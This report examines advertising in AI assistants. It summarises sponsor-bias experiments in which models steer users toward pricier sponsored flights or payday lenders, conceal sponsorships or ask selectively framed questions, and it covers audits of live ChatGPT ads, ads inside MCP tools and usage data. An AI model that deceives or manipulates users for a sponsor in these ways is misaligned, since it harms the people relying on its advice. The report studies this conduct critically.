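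Commercial bias could also reach ChatGPT's answers without passing through the ad system. If OpenAI counted ad revenue among the results of its A/B tests, it might release a model that talks more about things to buy, even though the model was never given an ad. OpenAI has committed not to optimize replies for revenue, which prohibits this, but running ads on separate code cannot enforce that commitment.

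## Tests of models instructed to favour a sponsor

OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Several research teams have tested what models do when a sponsor can influence their answers, usually by naming the sponsor in the system prompt and checking what the model recommends. These experiments show how easily an operator could bias an assistant, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or any other company does so.

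### A flight at more than twice the price

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these tests in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, setting up 23 models as the assistant on a flight-booking website. The system prompt named three sponsoring airlines and included instructions to favor them, such as "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners." A customer asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to recommend one of two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The researchers describe the sponsored flight as almost twice as expensive, but at the midpoints of these ranges it cost about 2.25 times as much.

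Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the customer asked the model to book the cheaper airline, and the researchers checked whether it still brought up the sponsored flight. In a third, they told the model to promote sponsors "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit." Some users asked for help with a math problem, and the sponsors were study services such as Chegg. Others were short of money, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high cost.

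The table shows results for four leading models of the time. Where the paper gives several figures, the table shows their average across the kinds of customer and prompt.

| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Brought it up unasked | Left out the sponsorship when bringing it up | Promoted a study service | Promoted a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 37% | 47% | Over 60% |
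| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 88% | 89% | 0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 80% | 70% | 39% | Over 60% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 74% | 98% | 25% | 0–1% |

Models often protected users in some situations but not others. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned the sponsored flight, it rarely disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast pushed sponsors hardest but was the most open about the sponsorships. None of the instructions told the models to hide a sponsorship, but Wu and colleagues note that failing to disclose one could still break US rules on deceptive advertising.

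The models' bias came from what they recommended, praised or left out. They did not lie about prices, flight times or stopovers, and they attempted every math problem themselves instead of just sending the user to a sponsor.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored flight 28 to 50 percent of the time according to the text, but 56 to 90 percent according to the table. Gemini 3 Pro promoted study services in 39 percent of replies according to one passage and 31 percent according to another. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but small differences between models deserve little weight.

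The travel blog post *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, on View from the Wing, objects that the models were just following instructions, which is normally good. It also argues that the cheapest flight is not always the best, since a wealthy traveler might happily pay more for a better airline.

The first objection is fair for the flights, since a booking site may legitimately ask its assistant to promote partners, and customers may expect that from a shop. It is much weaker for the payday lenders, because the model was told to promote them only when doing so benefited the user. A model that recommended an expensive loan to someone short on rent was using poor judgment, not just obeying. The possibility that the sponsored airlines were better doesn't explain the results well either, because the researchers picked the sponsors at random, so the sponsored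 airline was as likely to be the worse one.

### Richer customers got more expensive advice

The researchers gave some customers privileged backgrounds, such as neurosurgeon or senior attorney, and others less privileged ones, such as warehouse worker or single parent. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to privileged customers 64.1 percent of the time and to less privileged customers 48.6 percent of the time. Only eight of the 23 models recommended it to less privileged customers more than half the time. Letting a model reason before answering tended to widen the gap, mostly by raising the rate for privileged customers.

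Gemini 3 Pro had one of the largest gaps between privileged and less privileged customers in how often it recommended the sponsored flight, 57 percentage points. The paper gives a rate of 65 percent for privileged customers but three different rates for less privileged customers: 27, 0 and 8 percent. The 8 percent figure is probably right, because it is the only one that fits both the gap and the model's overall average.

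The customer descriptions differed in the reason for the trip as well as in wealth. Privileged customers were flying to a concert, a retreat or a vacation, while the others had to deal with a family emergency or an urgent problem at home. The models may have responded partly to this difference.

A follow-up experiment separated these factors better by stating how much money the customer had and what commission the website would earn. Wu and colleagues then estimated how much each mattered to a model, using a formula that amounts to this:

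log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = a − b × (extra cost ÷ customer's wealth) + c × commission in dollars

Here a is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, b is how much it responds to the cost to the customer, and c is how much it responds to the company's income. The sponsored ticket costs $1,350 and the alternative costs $600. The extra $750 is 15 percent of the wealth of a customer with $5,000, but less than 0.4 percent for one with $200,000. Raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent increases the company's income per sponsored ticket from $13.50 to $270.

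Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but they responded less strongly and less consistently to the commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo in *Just Ask for a Table* and found the same pattern. The table shows how often the model recommended the sponsored flight in 100 trials of each combination.

| Commission | Customer has $500 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
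|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

A commission 20 times as large made no clear difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo seems to have followed the request to favor sponsors regardless of how much the company would earn, and to have made exceptions mainly when the customer obviously couldn't pay.

Some models recommended the sponsored flight even when customers could afford neither option. With reasoning turned on, Grok 4.1 Fast did so for 93 percent of the less privileged customers and all of the privileged ones.

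### What the reproduction confirmed

Maier and colleagues repeated the main experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and ten open-weight (publicly downloadable) models that Wu's team had not tested. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47 percent of the time on average, with rates from 17 percent for Phi-4-mini to 81 percent for Qwen3.5-9B. All ten recommended it more often to privileged customers, but the gap was clear for only three models when each was considered separately.

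The reproduction confirms that a mild instruction can lead many models to recommend a much more expensive flight. Only three of the 12 models did so more than half the time, however, which gives less support to the claim that most models do.

That count depends partly on which model does the scoring. Maier and colleagues had three language models classify the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models. GPT-4o classified 47 percent as recommending the sponsored flight, compared with 65 percent for gpt-oss-120b and 71 percent for GPT-4o mini. This 24-point spread is larger than many of the differences between the tested models.

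The researchers also report that GPT-3.5 Turbo's general tendency to recommend the sponsor closely matched the original result, at 0.81 compared with 0.86. But the original figure appears to be a probability, while the new one is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of about 69 percent. If so, the two results are about 17 percentage points apart.

Three mistakes in their first attempt show how easily such a test can go wrong:

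- They limited the judge to 64 tokens, or pieces of text. A judge that reasons before answering used them all up and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations came out at 4.7 percent.
- Some models put their answers in a field meant for reasoning. The software saved these replies as blank, and no judge ever read them.
- The judge could see the tested model's private reasoning, which repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt. It counted this as telling the customer, so the rate of hidden sponsorships came out at just 3 percent.

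The first and third mistakes would have made the models look far safer than they were. The original paper's description was not detailed enough to prevent any of the three, so anyone repeating the test also needs the original code.

### A short request that removes the bias

Maier and colleagues also tested how customers could protect themselves. They added one of four requests, none longer than 30 tokens, to the customer's message.

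| Customer's request | Sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

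The request that worked best asked the model for a table and also told it to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. The instruction to pick the cheapest flight worked nearly as well by itself for the open-weight models, and the researchers did not test the table request alone. The table may therefore have contributed little, although the paper's title attributes the effect to it.

The result is still useful because customers who state what they want can often override the operator's preference, but they have to suspect a problem first. The model also always received a list that included the cheaper flight. If a website removed that flight, asking for a table would not reveal it.

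The researchers see harmful products as an exception. In their test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted payday lending to people in financial trouble in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. They argue that someone in a financial emergency is in no position to compare offers, so only safety training would help. They did not test whether the four requests would help these users.

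The payday figures are probably too high as well. The researchers counted any reply that contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan," including replies that warned against such loans. They checked 30 replies by hand and estimate that this inflated the count by less than 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to show that, because even with no errors among them, the true error rate could be close to 10 percent.

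### Whom the assistant works for

The booking experiments gave each model a job at the company selling the tickets. According to Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Wadi and Ma (2026) studied the effect of this role in *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* by varying which party a shopping agent worked for. In their subtitle, they call their finding "role-induced sponsorship bias," meaning that the assigned role can itself bias a model toward sponsors.

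In the flight tests, GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time when the system prompt told it to act only in the customer's interest, compared with 45 percent without that instruction. Most of the models in the original test also became more helpful to customers under this instruction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini were exceptions, and often still recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time. An operator can't assume that a one-sentence instruction like this will work on its chosen model without testing it.

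A sponsor could also influence a recommendation through the questions an assistant asks beforehand. In an example based on Li's experiment, two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries. One pair is more comfortable, and the other is much better on a third quality. The assistant asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" The shopper answers comfort and gets the comfortable pair, even if the third quality matters most to them. Both the assistant and the shopper have been truthful, and the recommendation fits everything the shopper said.

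Li had GPT-6 Sol write the questions in 40 simulated shopping cases. The same model then made the recommendation in a separate session, without being told who the sponsor was. With neutral questions, it chose the sponsored product 40 percent of the time. Telling GPT-6 Sol at the question stage that the platform would benefit from a sale, but that it should remain helpful, had no effect. When Li told it to ask about the sponsor's strongest point and avoid the rival's, the figure rose to 70 percent. This instruction made the result worse for the simulated shopper in 12 cases and better in none.

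Another model checked 20 of the biased conversations and judged every final recommendation consistent with what the shopper had said. It caught the problem only when it also considered whether the question had covered the important differences. Testers who score only the final answer would therefore miss this kind of influence.

### People often miss ads inside replies

Users who reliably notice sponsored advice can discount it or complain. *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024; later published as *Ads That Talk Back*) tested whether people notice it, using 179 participants and a chatbot built to look like ChatGPT. The chatbot guessed each person's interests from their messages, picked a related product at random and worked it into the reply. One group saw no ads, another saw unlabeled ads, and a third saw ads with a disclosure in the corner of the screen.

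Even with the disclosure, 49.15 percent of participants noticed no ads. That figure matches 29 people in a group of 59, which is about a third of the sample, so the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Many people noticed that the chatbot mentioned products but didn't think of this as advertising. Very few clicked on the disclosure, and several asked the chatbot about the ads instead.

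Participants found replies with unlabeled ads more credible and helpful than replies without ads. Once they learned about the ads, they considered the practice manipulative and intrusive, and the chatbot less trustworthy. A company that hid ads in replies could therefore have higher satisfaction scores until users found out.

Labels also change where people want an ad to appear. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 258 conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People made 18,576 judgments comparing the versions. They tended to prefer placements that made the ad less visible, and labeling the ad as sponsored shifted their preference toward the end of the reply. ChatGPT's first ads appeared at the bottom of the chat, which fits that preference. But advertisers want people to notice their ads, so they have a reason to push for other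 positions.

Ai and colleagues kept the answer the same in every version, so their benchmark covers the display of ads and not biased advice. They also tested language models as judges, and even the most consistent ones changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions. This is another reason to have people check the scores in sponsor tests.

### Purchases, newer models and training

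The flight experiments involved no real purchases. A model that recommends the sponsored flight 83 percent of the time would not sell it to 83 percent of customers, because some might see the price and look elsewhere. The best evidence on real choices comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which Li summarizes. In two experiments with 2,012 people choosing eBooks, a chatbot that actively promoted sponsored books got many more people to choose them than ordinary placement in search results did. When the researchers offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, they found no clear sign that the people persuaded by the chatbot valued their books less, though an unwanted eBook costs much less than an unnecessary $750 on a flight.

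The leading models in Wu's test date from late 2025, and companies have since released several newer generations. GPT-6 Sol's lack of response to a mild commercial instruction is encouraging, but the test was small, and the model received the instruction only when writing questions, not when recommending products. *CAVEAT* (2026) reports a less reassuring result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which acted as a shopper on a test website. The model bought the best product every time until the researchers added sponsored places near the top of the search results, and then it did so only 63.3 percent of the time. When they moved one inferior product into a sponsored place, the model's purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. The pressure came from the shop's page, so an assistant can favor sponsors even when its own company gives it no instructions to do so.

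Wu and colleagues influenced their models only through prompts, and they note that a company could use reward signals instead. A company that trained its model on completed sales might teach it to prefer certain sellers without naming a sponsor. Testers who compared the model's answers with and without a sponsor's instruction could then find no difference, because the same bias would affect both.

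## Outside measurements of live ChatGPT ads

In the sponsor tests, researchers chose the model, the instructions and the ads. Since February 2026, outsiders have also been able to study the ads that ChatGPT shows its users. They have measured who sees these ads, how often they appear and what data is sent with them. None of the main studies compared answers to the same questions with and without ads, so they did not test answer independence. In November, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Ads for Agents* that they knew of only one audit of ads in a chatbot open to the public.

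### Lower-income accounts saw more ads

Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* on August 5, 2026. It was a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run simulated accounts and record what a live service shows them. The team created 91 accounts to represent people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. They collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, using 335 prompts and more than 127,000 conversations.

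That is about three ads per hundred conversations. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), a later audit of the products that assistants recommend, found that ads were most common when the account asked for a product recommendation, appearing in 10 to 14 percent of those sessions.

The researchers built the accounts around neighborhood demographics. "Income" meant an area's median household income, and race also depended on the neighborhood an account appeared to belong to. These measures only roughly represent individuals, since people with very different incomes can live on the same street.

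Accounts from poorer areas were more likely to see ads, with an odds ratio of 0.98 for each extra $1,000 of income. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so each extra $1,000 lowered the odds of seeing an ad by about 2 percent. These reductions multiply. Over a difference of $50,000, the odds ratio is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

so the odds are about 64 percent lower. If an account from a $50,000 neighborhood saw ads in 3 percent of its conversations, one from a $100,000 neighborhood would see them in about 1.1 percent. The estimate is sensitive to rounding, because a true ratio anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985 would be reported as 0.98, and over $50,000 those two values give 0.28 and 0.47. It also assumes that the effect is the same at every income.

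The gap is large, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or its advertisers meant to target poorer people. For example, a discount supermarket might advertise only near its shops, which might be mostly in poorer areas. Accounts there would see more ads even if nobody had selected customers by income. The accounts' conversations may also have differed, or some audiences may have been valued more highly in the auction. The researchers could see which ads appeared but not why, and they say their study cannot explain the pattern.

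The 127,000 conversations also came from only 91 accounts, so a few unusual accounts could affect the income comparison. The team found no significant relationship between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small to be conclusive. The income gap may well be wider among real users, since richer people can more easily afford an ad-free plan.

The ads usually promoted a company rather than a particular product, and were "clearly separated from the LLM's response text." This is evidence that OpenAI kept its promise to separate ads visually from answers, at least before it introduced Sponsored Agents and visual ads. However, visual separation does not rule out bias in the answers themselves.

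### How often ads appear

Other outsiders have counted ads. WIRED did this on a small scale for its article "I Asked ChatGPT 500 Questions. Here Are the Ads I Saw Most Often." The results depend on which 500 questions the writer chose.

Companies that sell marketing services have run much larger counts. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in a June count, the marketing platform Evertune found ads in about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that on July 23, SE Ranking, which sells tools for tracking ads and search results, found ads on 25.9 percent of 50,006 commercial prompts in the US.

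The two percentages don't form a trend, because the companies asked different questions. The share also varied by topic within Evertune's count, where only 6.7 percent of responses about games had an ad. It can change quickly too. The marketing agency Seer Interactive first published three days of data in July in *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads*, then reported that the share of responses with ads had risen significantly once it had about two weeks of data.

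The counts also don't measure how often an ordinary user sees an ad. SE Ranking used only commercial prompts, while requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2 percent of ChatGPT conversations in a 2025 usage study cited in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*. A newer holiday count, which Southern (2026) describes in *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*, has the same limitation because it covers five shopping categories.

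The counts are more useful for checking OpenAI's promise to keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Deda found ads below 28.7 percent of ChatGPT's answers to healthcare prompts and 28.8 percent of its answers to news and politics prompts. The figures for AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, were 2.6 and 6.8 percent.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule. SE Ranking chose the categories, and many of its "News & Politics" prompts were about subscribing to a newspaper, which is not a sensitive subject. Its healthcare prompts may likewise have included people shopping for vitamins. But a tenfold difference from Google on the same prompts suggests that OpenAI applies a looser standard than Google does. Settling the question would require reading the healthcare prompts that drew ads and judging which ones a reasonable person would call sensitive.

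Some ads had little to do with the conversation. SE Ranking compared the meaning of each ad with that of its prompt, then paired ads with random prompts to see how similar unrelated texts usually are. About one ad in seven was no closer to its own prompt than to a random one. For example, someone who asked about a subscription to the Star-Ledger newspaper saw an ad for a Texas electricity company.

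### Do advertisers turn up in the answers?

SE Ranking came closest to testing answer independence, because it also checked whether each advertiser appeared in the answer above its ad. Among 12,974 answers with an ad, ChatGPT cited the advertiser's website in 3.63 percent and named the brand in 4.44 percent. It cited the ad's exact landing page only 12 times.

OpenAI was evidently not routinely inserting advertisers into answers, which would be the crudest kind of bias. More than 95 percent of answers above an ad did not name the advertiser, and ads may not have caused the mentions in the rest.

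The figures can't rule out a smaller effect, because SE Ranking did not measure how often ChatGPT names the same brands when no ad is involved. Ads made no difference if ChatGPT would name those brands in 4.4 percent of comparable answers anyway, but they might have more than quadrupled the rate if it is usually 1 percent. We should also expect some overlap because OpenAI says it chooses ads to fit the conversation, and a hotel-booking site that advertises under travel questions is also likely to be relevant to the answers.

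A company could favor advertisers in ways this check would miss, such as leaving out a cheaper rival or recommending an advertiser in conversations without ads. The averages also depend heavily on how often a few large advertisers are cited. One comparison site, BestMoney, accounted for at least 13.6 percent of the ads.

SE Ranking also has an interest in the result, because its products help businesses track their mentions in ChatGPT's answers. Deda tells businesses that buying ads won't get them into those answers and that they must earn mentions by other means. This interest doesn't make the count wrong, but it may explain why the article bases firm advice on the overlap without the missing comparison.

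*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a laboratory study that compared models' choices with and without ads. It tested 12 models on 33 clinical cases written by physicians. The models picked the drug in question 35 percent of the time without an ad for it and 47.6 percent of the time with a clearly labeled one. The study did not test the live ChatGPT, where OpenAI says the model has no access to the ad unless the user shares it. Keeping ads from the model is very important, because in the study a label alone did not stop the ad from affecting the models' choices.

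### What travels with the reply

In April 2026, Buchodi captured the traffic ChatGPT sends while it answers and found that ads arrive in the same data stream as the reply. The ads also carry tokens, codes that link a click to what the person later does on the merchant's website.

The tokens are good evidence of tracking. If a shop reports a sale along with the token, OpenAI can connect the purchase to one ad. This is compatible with its promise to give advertisers only totals, because OpenAI can keep the detailed record to itself. But OpenAI can still learn which kinds of conversation lead to sales, and a company would need this information to choose between versions of its assistant by sales.

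The shared data stream is much weaker evidence of whether advertising influences the replies. It shows how the reply and the ad reach the user's device, but any influence on the reply would happen earlier, on OpenAI's servers. One system can write the reply and another can pick the ad before both are sent over the same connection. Separate streams would not have proved independence either, since OpenAI could give the model an advertiser's name and still deliver the ad separately. Outside observers can see only the finished reply, not the instructions or training behind it.

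### A change 46 days before the announcement

Seer Interactive's *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* examined 206,412 ChatGPT responses tracked for 43 brands between November 14, 2025, and January 22, 2026. The average number of sources cited per response rose from 5.7 to 10.4 around December 1, and OpenAI announced ads on January 16. Seer Interactive called the increase in sources a "smoking gun" for secret preparations to launch ads, although the study did not look at ads.

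The rise in citations is probably real, because both the increase and the sample are large. The explanation is a guess based on timing. OpenAI also released GPT-5.2 that December, and a new model or a change to web search could easily alter how many sources ChatGPT cites. Holiday shopping may have changed the answers too. The agency's statistical tests can show that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but not which of these causes produced it.

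The other evidence is weaker still. Seer Interactive reports that 55.8 percent of the brands (24 of 43) lost visibility before the announcement, but about half would have done so if each brand's visibility had drifted up or down at random. It also reports growth in questions with commercial intent, but those questions come from a tracking tool, not from ChatGPT, so the growth may only mean that the tracked prompts had changed.

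Seer Interactive also interprets a rise, a fall and a one-day jump in brands' visibility as preparation for ads, so it is hard to think of a result that would count against its explanation. Average visibility rose from 41.3 percent in November to 46.2 percent in December, which the agency calls testing. The agency describes the drop to 43.7 percent in early January as creating "scarcity" before the sale of ads, even though visibility was still above its November level. It suggests that the one-day jump on January 16 may have been a "showcase" to soften the reaction to the news.

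ChatGPT showed its first ad on February 9, ten weeks after the citations changed. If the change had favored advertisers, the brands that gained visibility should have later bought ads, but Seer Interactive does not report that they did. Its article ends by offering the agency's own tracking service to brands worried about what else might be changing. The agency therefore had a reason to prefer the alarming explanation, which could still be right, but it did not test the ordinary ones.

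### Ads in the tools that agents use

OpenAI can label the ads it sells, but an assistant may also read ads from other sources. AI agents often use outside tools to search for products or look up prices, and many of these tools connect through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool's operator can put paid links in its results. The model reads those results as part of its context, the text on which it bases its answer, so keeping the assistant company's own ad system separate doesn't protect against these ads.

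Pouryousef and colleagues measured how common advertising was among MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) in November 2026. They found 101,363 servers that responded without a password, then sent harmless queries to as many of the read-only tools as they could and looked for ads. They found evidence of advertising on 579 servers, or 0.57 percent. Of these, 226 returned ads in their results, and the other 353 only mentioned advertising in their descriptions.

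Ads in tools were rare. The true number is probably higher, because the researchers could not query servers that required a login and tried only a few questions on each tool. They also counted servers rather than how often people used them, and one popular shopping tool with ads could reach more people than thousands of rarely used tools.

Most of the ads were affiliate links, which pay the tool's operator a commission if someone buys. These links don't necessarily change what the agent recommends, since an operator can add a commission code to a result that would have appeared anyway. Paid placements are more worrying because they can change which products the agent sees and in what order. The researchers identified only 197 of them, on nine servers.

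To see whether ads depended on the question, the team repeated queries to 171 tools and compared the ads using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of ads two responses share divided by the number of distinct ads across both. Two responses with four ads each, three of them shared, would score 3/5, or 0.6. Identical queries scored 0.94 on average. The score fell by 0.42 when the topic changed, and by 0.40 when the topic stayed the same but the request changed, usually from a plain query to a request to "buy" the item online. Results varied widely among tools, and changing the topic had no effect on the ads from 45 percent of them.

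The labels did not adapt in this way. Only 9.3 percent of the ads carried an explicit sponsored label, and 42 percent had none of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, which included the advertiser's name and the reason for choosing the ad. About 65 percent of the links also hid where they led.

Operators may earn more by leaving ads unlabeled. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored." Ordinary ad blockers offer little help, because a widely used blocklist recognized only 4.5 percent of the ad links.

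The study covers only what the tool returns, so it does not show whether an assistant would recommend the advertised product or pass on any label. A model can drop a label while summarizing. In the flight-booking tests, several models usually did not mention the sponsorship even though their instructions named the sponsors.

The researchers propose adding standard fields to MCP results for whether an item is paid for, who paid and where its link leads. The app could show this information to the user regardless of what the model wrote. An operator could leave the fields blank, but the app could catch some omissions by checking the links for commission codes.

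## Third-party data on time spent and retention

Companies that make assistants publish how many people use them, but seldom how much time those people spend on them or how many come back. Outsiders get these figures from market research firms, which estimate them from samples. The estimates are good enough to show that use has grown greatly since 2024, but they rarely show why.

### How the firms count

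Many firms estimate usage by tracking the devices of a volunteer panel. Suppose a firm has 20,000 panelists in a country of 250 million adults, and 2 percent of the panelists opened a certain assistant last month. The firm would estimate that the assistant had 5 million users. That estimate rests on 400 panelists, so chance could put it off by about 10 percent. If only 20 panelists had opened the assistant, the margin would be over 40 percent, so a sudden jump in a small assistant's estimated users may be partly noise. A bigger panel reduces this error but still leaves out people who would never agree to tracking.

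Firms combine panel data with data from other sources. Many app makers use software kits from other companies, for example to show ads or record crashes, and the owner of a kit can collect data on how people use those apps. Browser extensions and internet providers can record which sites people visit. Firms also estimate downloads and spending from the rankings that app stores publish.

Other firms buy anonymized card transaction data and look for monthly charges from OpenAI or Anthropic. These charges are good evidence of whether subscribers stay, because when they stop, the subscriber has usually canceled. But the data leaves out free users, and a subscription bought on an iPhone may show up only as a payment to Apple.

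Sensor Tower, Similarweb, Apptopia and Comscore publish figures on assistants. Similarweb combines a panel of millions of internet users with data shared by websites and public information, according to *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD's AI team. Comscore bases its chatbot rankings on a panel of people who have opted in to tracking (Blakely, 2026, *Consumer AI Chatbots Keep Climbing in March*). Apptopia uses phone data and a user panel, and Sensor Tower models app use and app-store spending.

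| Source of estimates | What it mainly observes | What it tends to miss | Who buys the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor Tower | App use, app-store spending and web visits | Subscriptions bought on a company's own website | App makers and advertisers |
| Similarweb | Web visits, with separate estimates for apps | Apps, when an analyst uses only the web figures | Marketers |
| Apptopia | Phone apps | Desktop use | Investors |
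| Comscore | Desktop and mobile visits | Developers' and companies' use behind the scenes | Advertisers and publishers |
| Card panels | Payments | Free users and business invoices | Mostly investors |

Use of assistants inside other products is hard to measure with any of these methods. Someone may use Gemini through an Android phone, Meta AI through WhatsApp or Copilot through Word without opening a separate app. Work accounts are also hard to observe because employers often control what software runs on office computers.

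The firms may choose which findings to emphasize with their customers in mind. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* tells marketers that covering ChatGPT alone is no longer enough, and the company publishes guidance on making brands visible across several assistants. Apptopia's customers are investors, who pay to hear early that an app is in trouble. The estimates may still be right, but they are best read separately from the headlines.

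### What the measures mean

Four simple calculations cover most of the figures in these reports:

- Daily over monthly users = daily active users ÷ monthly active users
- Day-30 retention = new users active 30 days after joining ÷ all users who joined on the same day
- Sessions per day = sessions in a day ÷ that day's active users
- Minutes per user = total minutes ÷ active users in the same period

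A cohort curve plots a group's retention for each day, week or month after the group joined. Comparing the curves for people who joined in March and people who joined in September shows whether the product has become better at keeping newcomers. An average across all users can't show this, because it mixes newcomers with people who have stayed for years.

The measures also fit together. The average monthly user's time per day equals

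(daily ÷ monthly users) × sessions per day × minutes per session

A company can raise total time spent by bringing people back on more days, getting them to open the app more often or keeping them longer each time. Reminders and daily briefings should mostly affect how often people return, while teasers at the end of replies should mostly affect how long they stay.

Retention can rise while time spent falls. In an invented example, 1,000 people start using an assistant in March and another 1,000 start in September, after the company releases a faster model.

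| Thirty days after joining | March group | September group |
|---|---|---|
| People still active | 300 | 400 |
| Day-30 retention | 30% | 40% |
| Average minutes that day | 20 | 12 |
| Total minutes | 6,000 | 4,800 |

Suppose that 300 of the 400 people in the September group would have stayed anyway, and now spend 14 minutes each because answers arrive sooner. The other 100 would have left under the old model, but now stay and spend 6 minutes a day on one quick question. Everybody is better served, even though the drop in average minutes would make the product look like it is in decline.

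### ChatGPT's app in autumn 2025

Time spent in ChatGPT's app also fell in the United States in 2025, from a peak of 28 minutes a day on July 30 to 20.5 minutes by October, Apptopia estimated. Among Gen Z users it fell from 31 minutes to 18. But fewer people were abandoning the app, according to *ChatGPT’s mobile app is seeing slowing download growth and daily use*, a TechCrunch article based on Apptopia's data.

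In data for a slightly different period, average time per daily user had dropped 22.5 percent since July, and sessions per daily user 20.7 percent. The average session was therefore only about 2 percent shorter, and almost all of the decline in time came from people opening the app less often.

According to Futurism, Apptopia argued that people had not simply become more efficient with their prompts, because both time spent and sessions were falling. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a better first answer can also reduce sessions by saving someone from opening the app again later. Students and office workers may also have moved to laptops after the summer, which estimates of app use would not count.

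Average minutes fell. If the app had fewer casual visitors, the average should have risen, because the remaining users would have been keener. Regular users were therefore probably spending less time in the app as well.

TechCrunch suggested that less flattering models might be part of the reason for the decline, pointing to the changes after the April update and to GPT-5. The April changes are an unlikely cause because daily minutes peaked three months after OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. GPT-5 is a more plausible cause because it was released on August 7, a week after the peak. But Google's Gemini app became very popular for image editing at the end of August, so competition could explain some of the later decline. If GPT-5 was responsible, the decline would be an example of a company losing engagement by making its assistant less sycophantic, and would help explain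 why OpenAI's managers worried in October that the safer model was not connecting with users.

### The latest figures

*State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of Sensor Tower's annual report, provides the most direct comparison of time spent. ChatGPT users averaged about 215 minutes a month, Claude users 120 and Gemini users 100. Claude's average had risen by 40 minutes and Gemini's by 14. The summary, published in June, does not specify the country or month for these averages.

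The monthly total of 215 minutes per user is roughly compatible with Apptopia's estimate. It works out to about 7 minutes a day for each monthly user, while Apptopia estimated an average of 20.5 minutes for each person who opened the app on a given day. Both could be true if about 35 percent of monthly users open ChatGPT on a typical day. The two figures cover different dates and perhaps different countries, so this is only a plausibility check.

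For some assistants, market share or audience size is the more useful recent figure. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) gives shares of daily app users in the United States. Fortune (2026) used earlier Apptopia data for Grok, and the marketing agency Salience reported Similarweb's figures for Meta AI.

| Assistant | Estimate | Country, platform and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 38.1% of daily users, down from 45.3% in January | US, apps, April 2026 | Apptopia |
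| Gemini | About 25% of daily users | US, apps, April 2026 | Apptopia |
| Claude | 13.1% of daily users, up from 1.5% in January | US, apps, April 2026 | Apptopia |
| Grok | 15.2% share, up from 1.6% a year earlier | Apparently US, apps, January 2026 | Fortune |
| Copilot | 5.02 million visitors | US, desktop, March 2026 | Blakely |
| Meta AI | 435% more monthly users than in June 2025 | US, apps, May 2026 | Salience |

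Meta AI's growth rate looks very high partly because its standalone app started small. Comscore's *AI Assistants Head into 2026 on a High Note* (2026) reports 1.3 million mobile visitors to Meta's assistant in December 2025, compared with 34.5 million for ChatGPT. This count may exclude people who use Meta AI inside the company's social apps.

Apptopia also provides the best public data on whether people keep using AI apps. It groups people by how often they use any AI app and follows them month to month. Between December 2025 and April 2026, frequent users grew from 6.8 to 8.5 percent of the people it tracks. About 68 percent of frequent users were still frequent users a month later, and almost none had stopped altogether. Each month, half of the infrequent users stopped, and about a quarter of the people who had already stopped came back.

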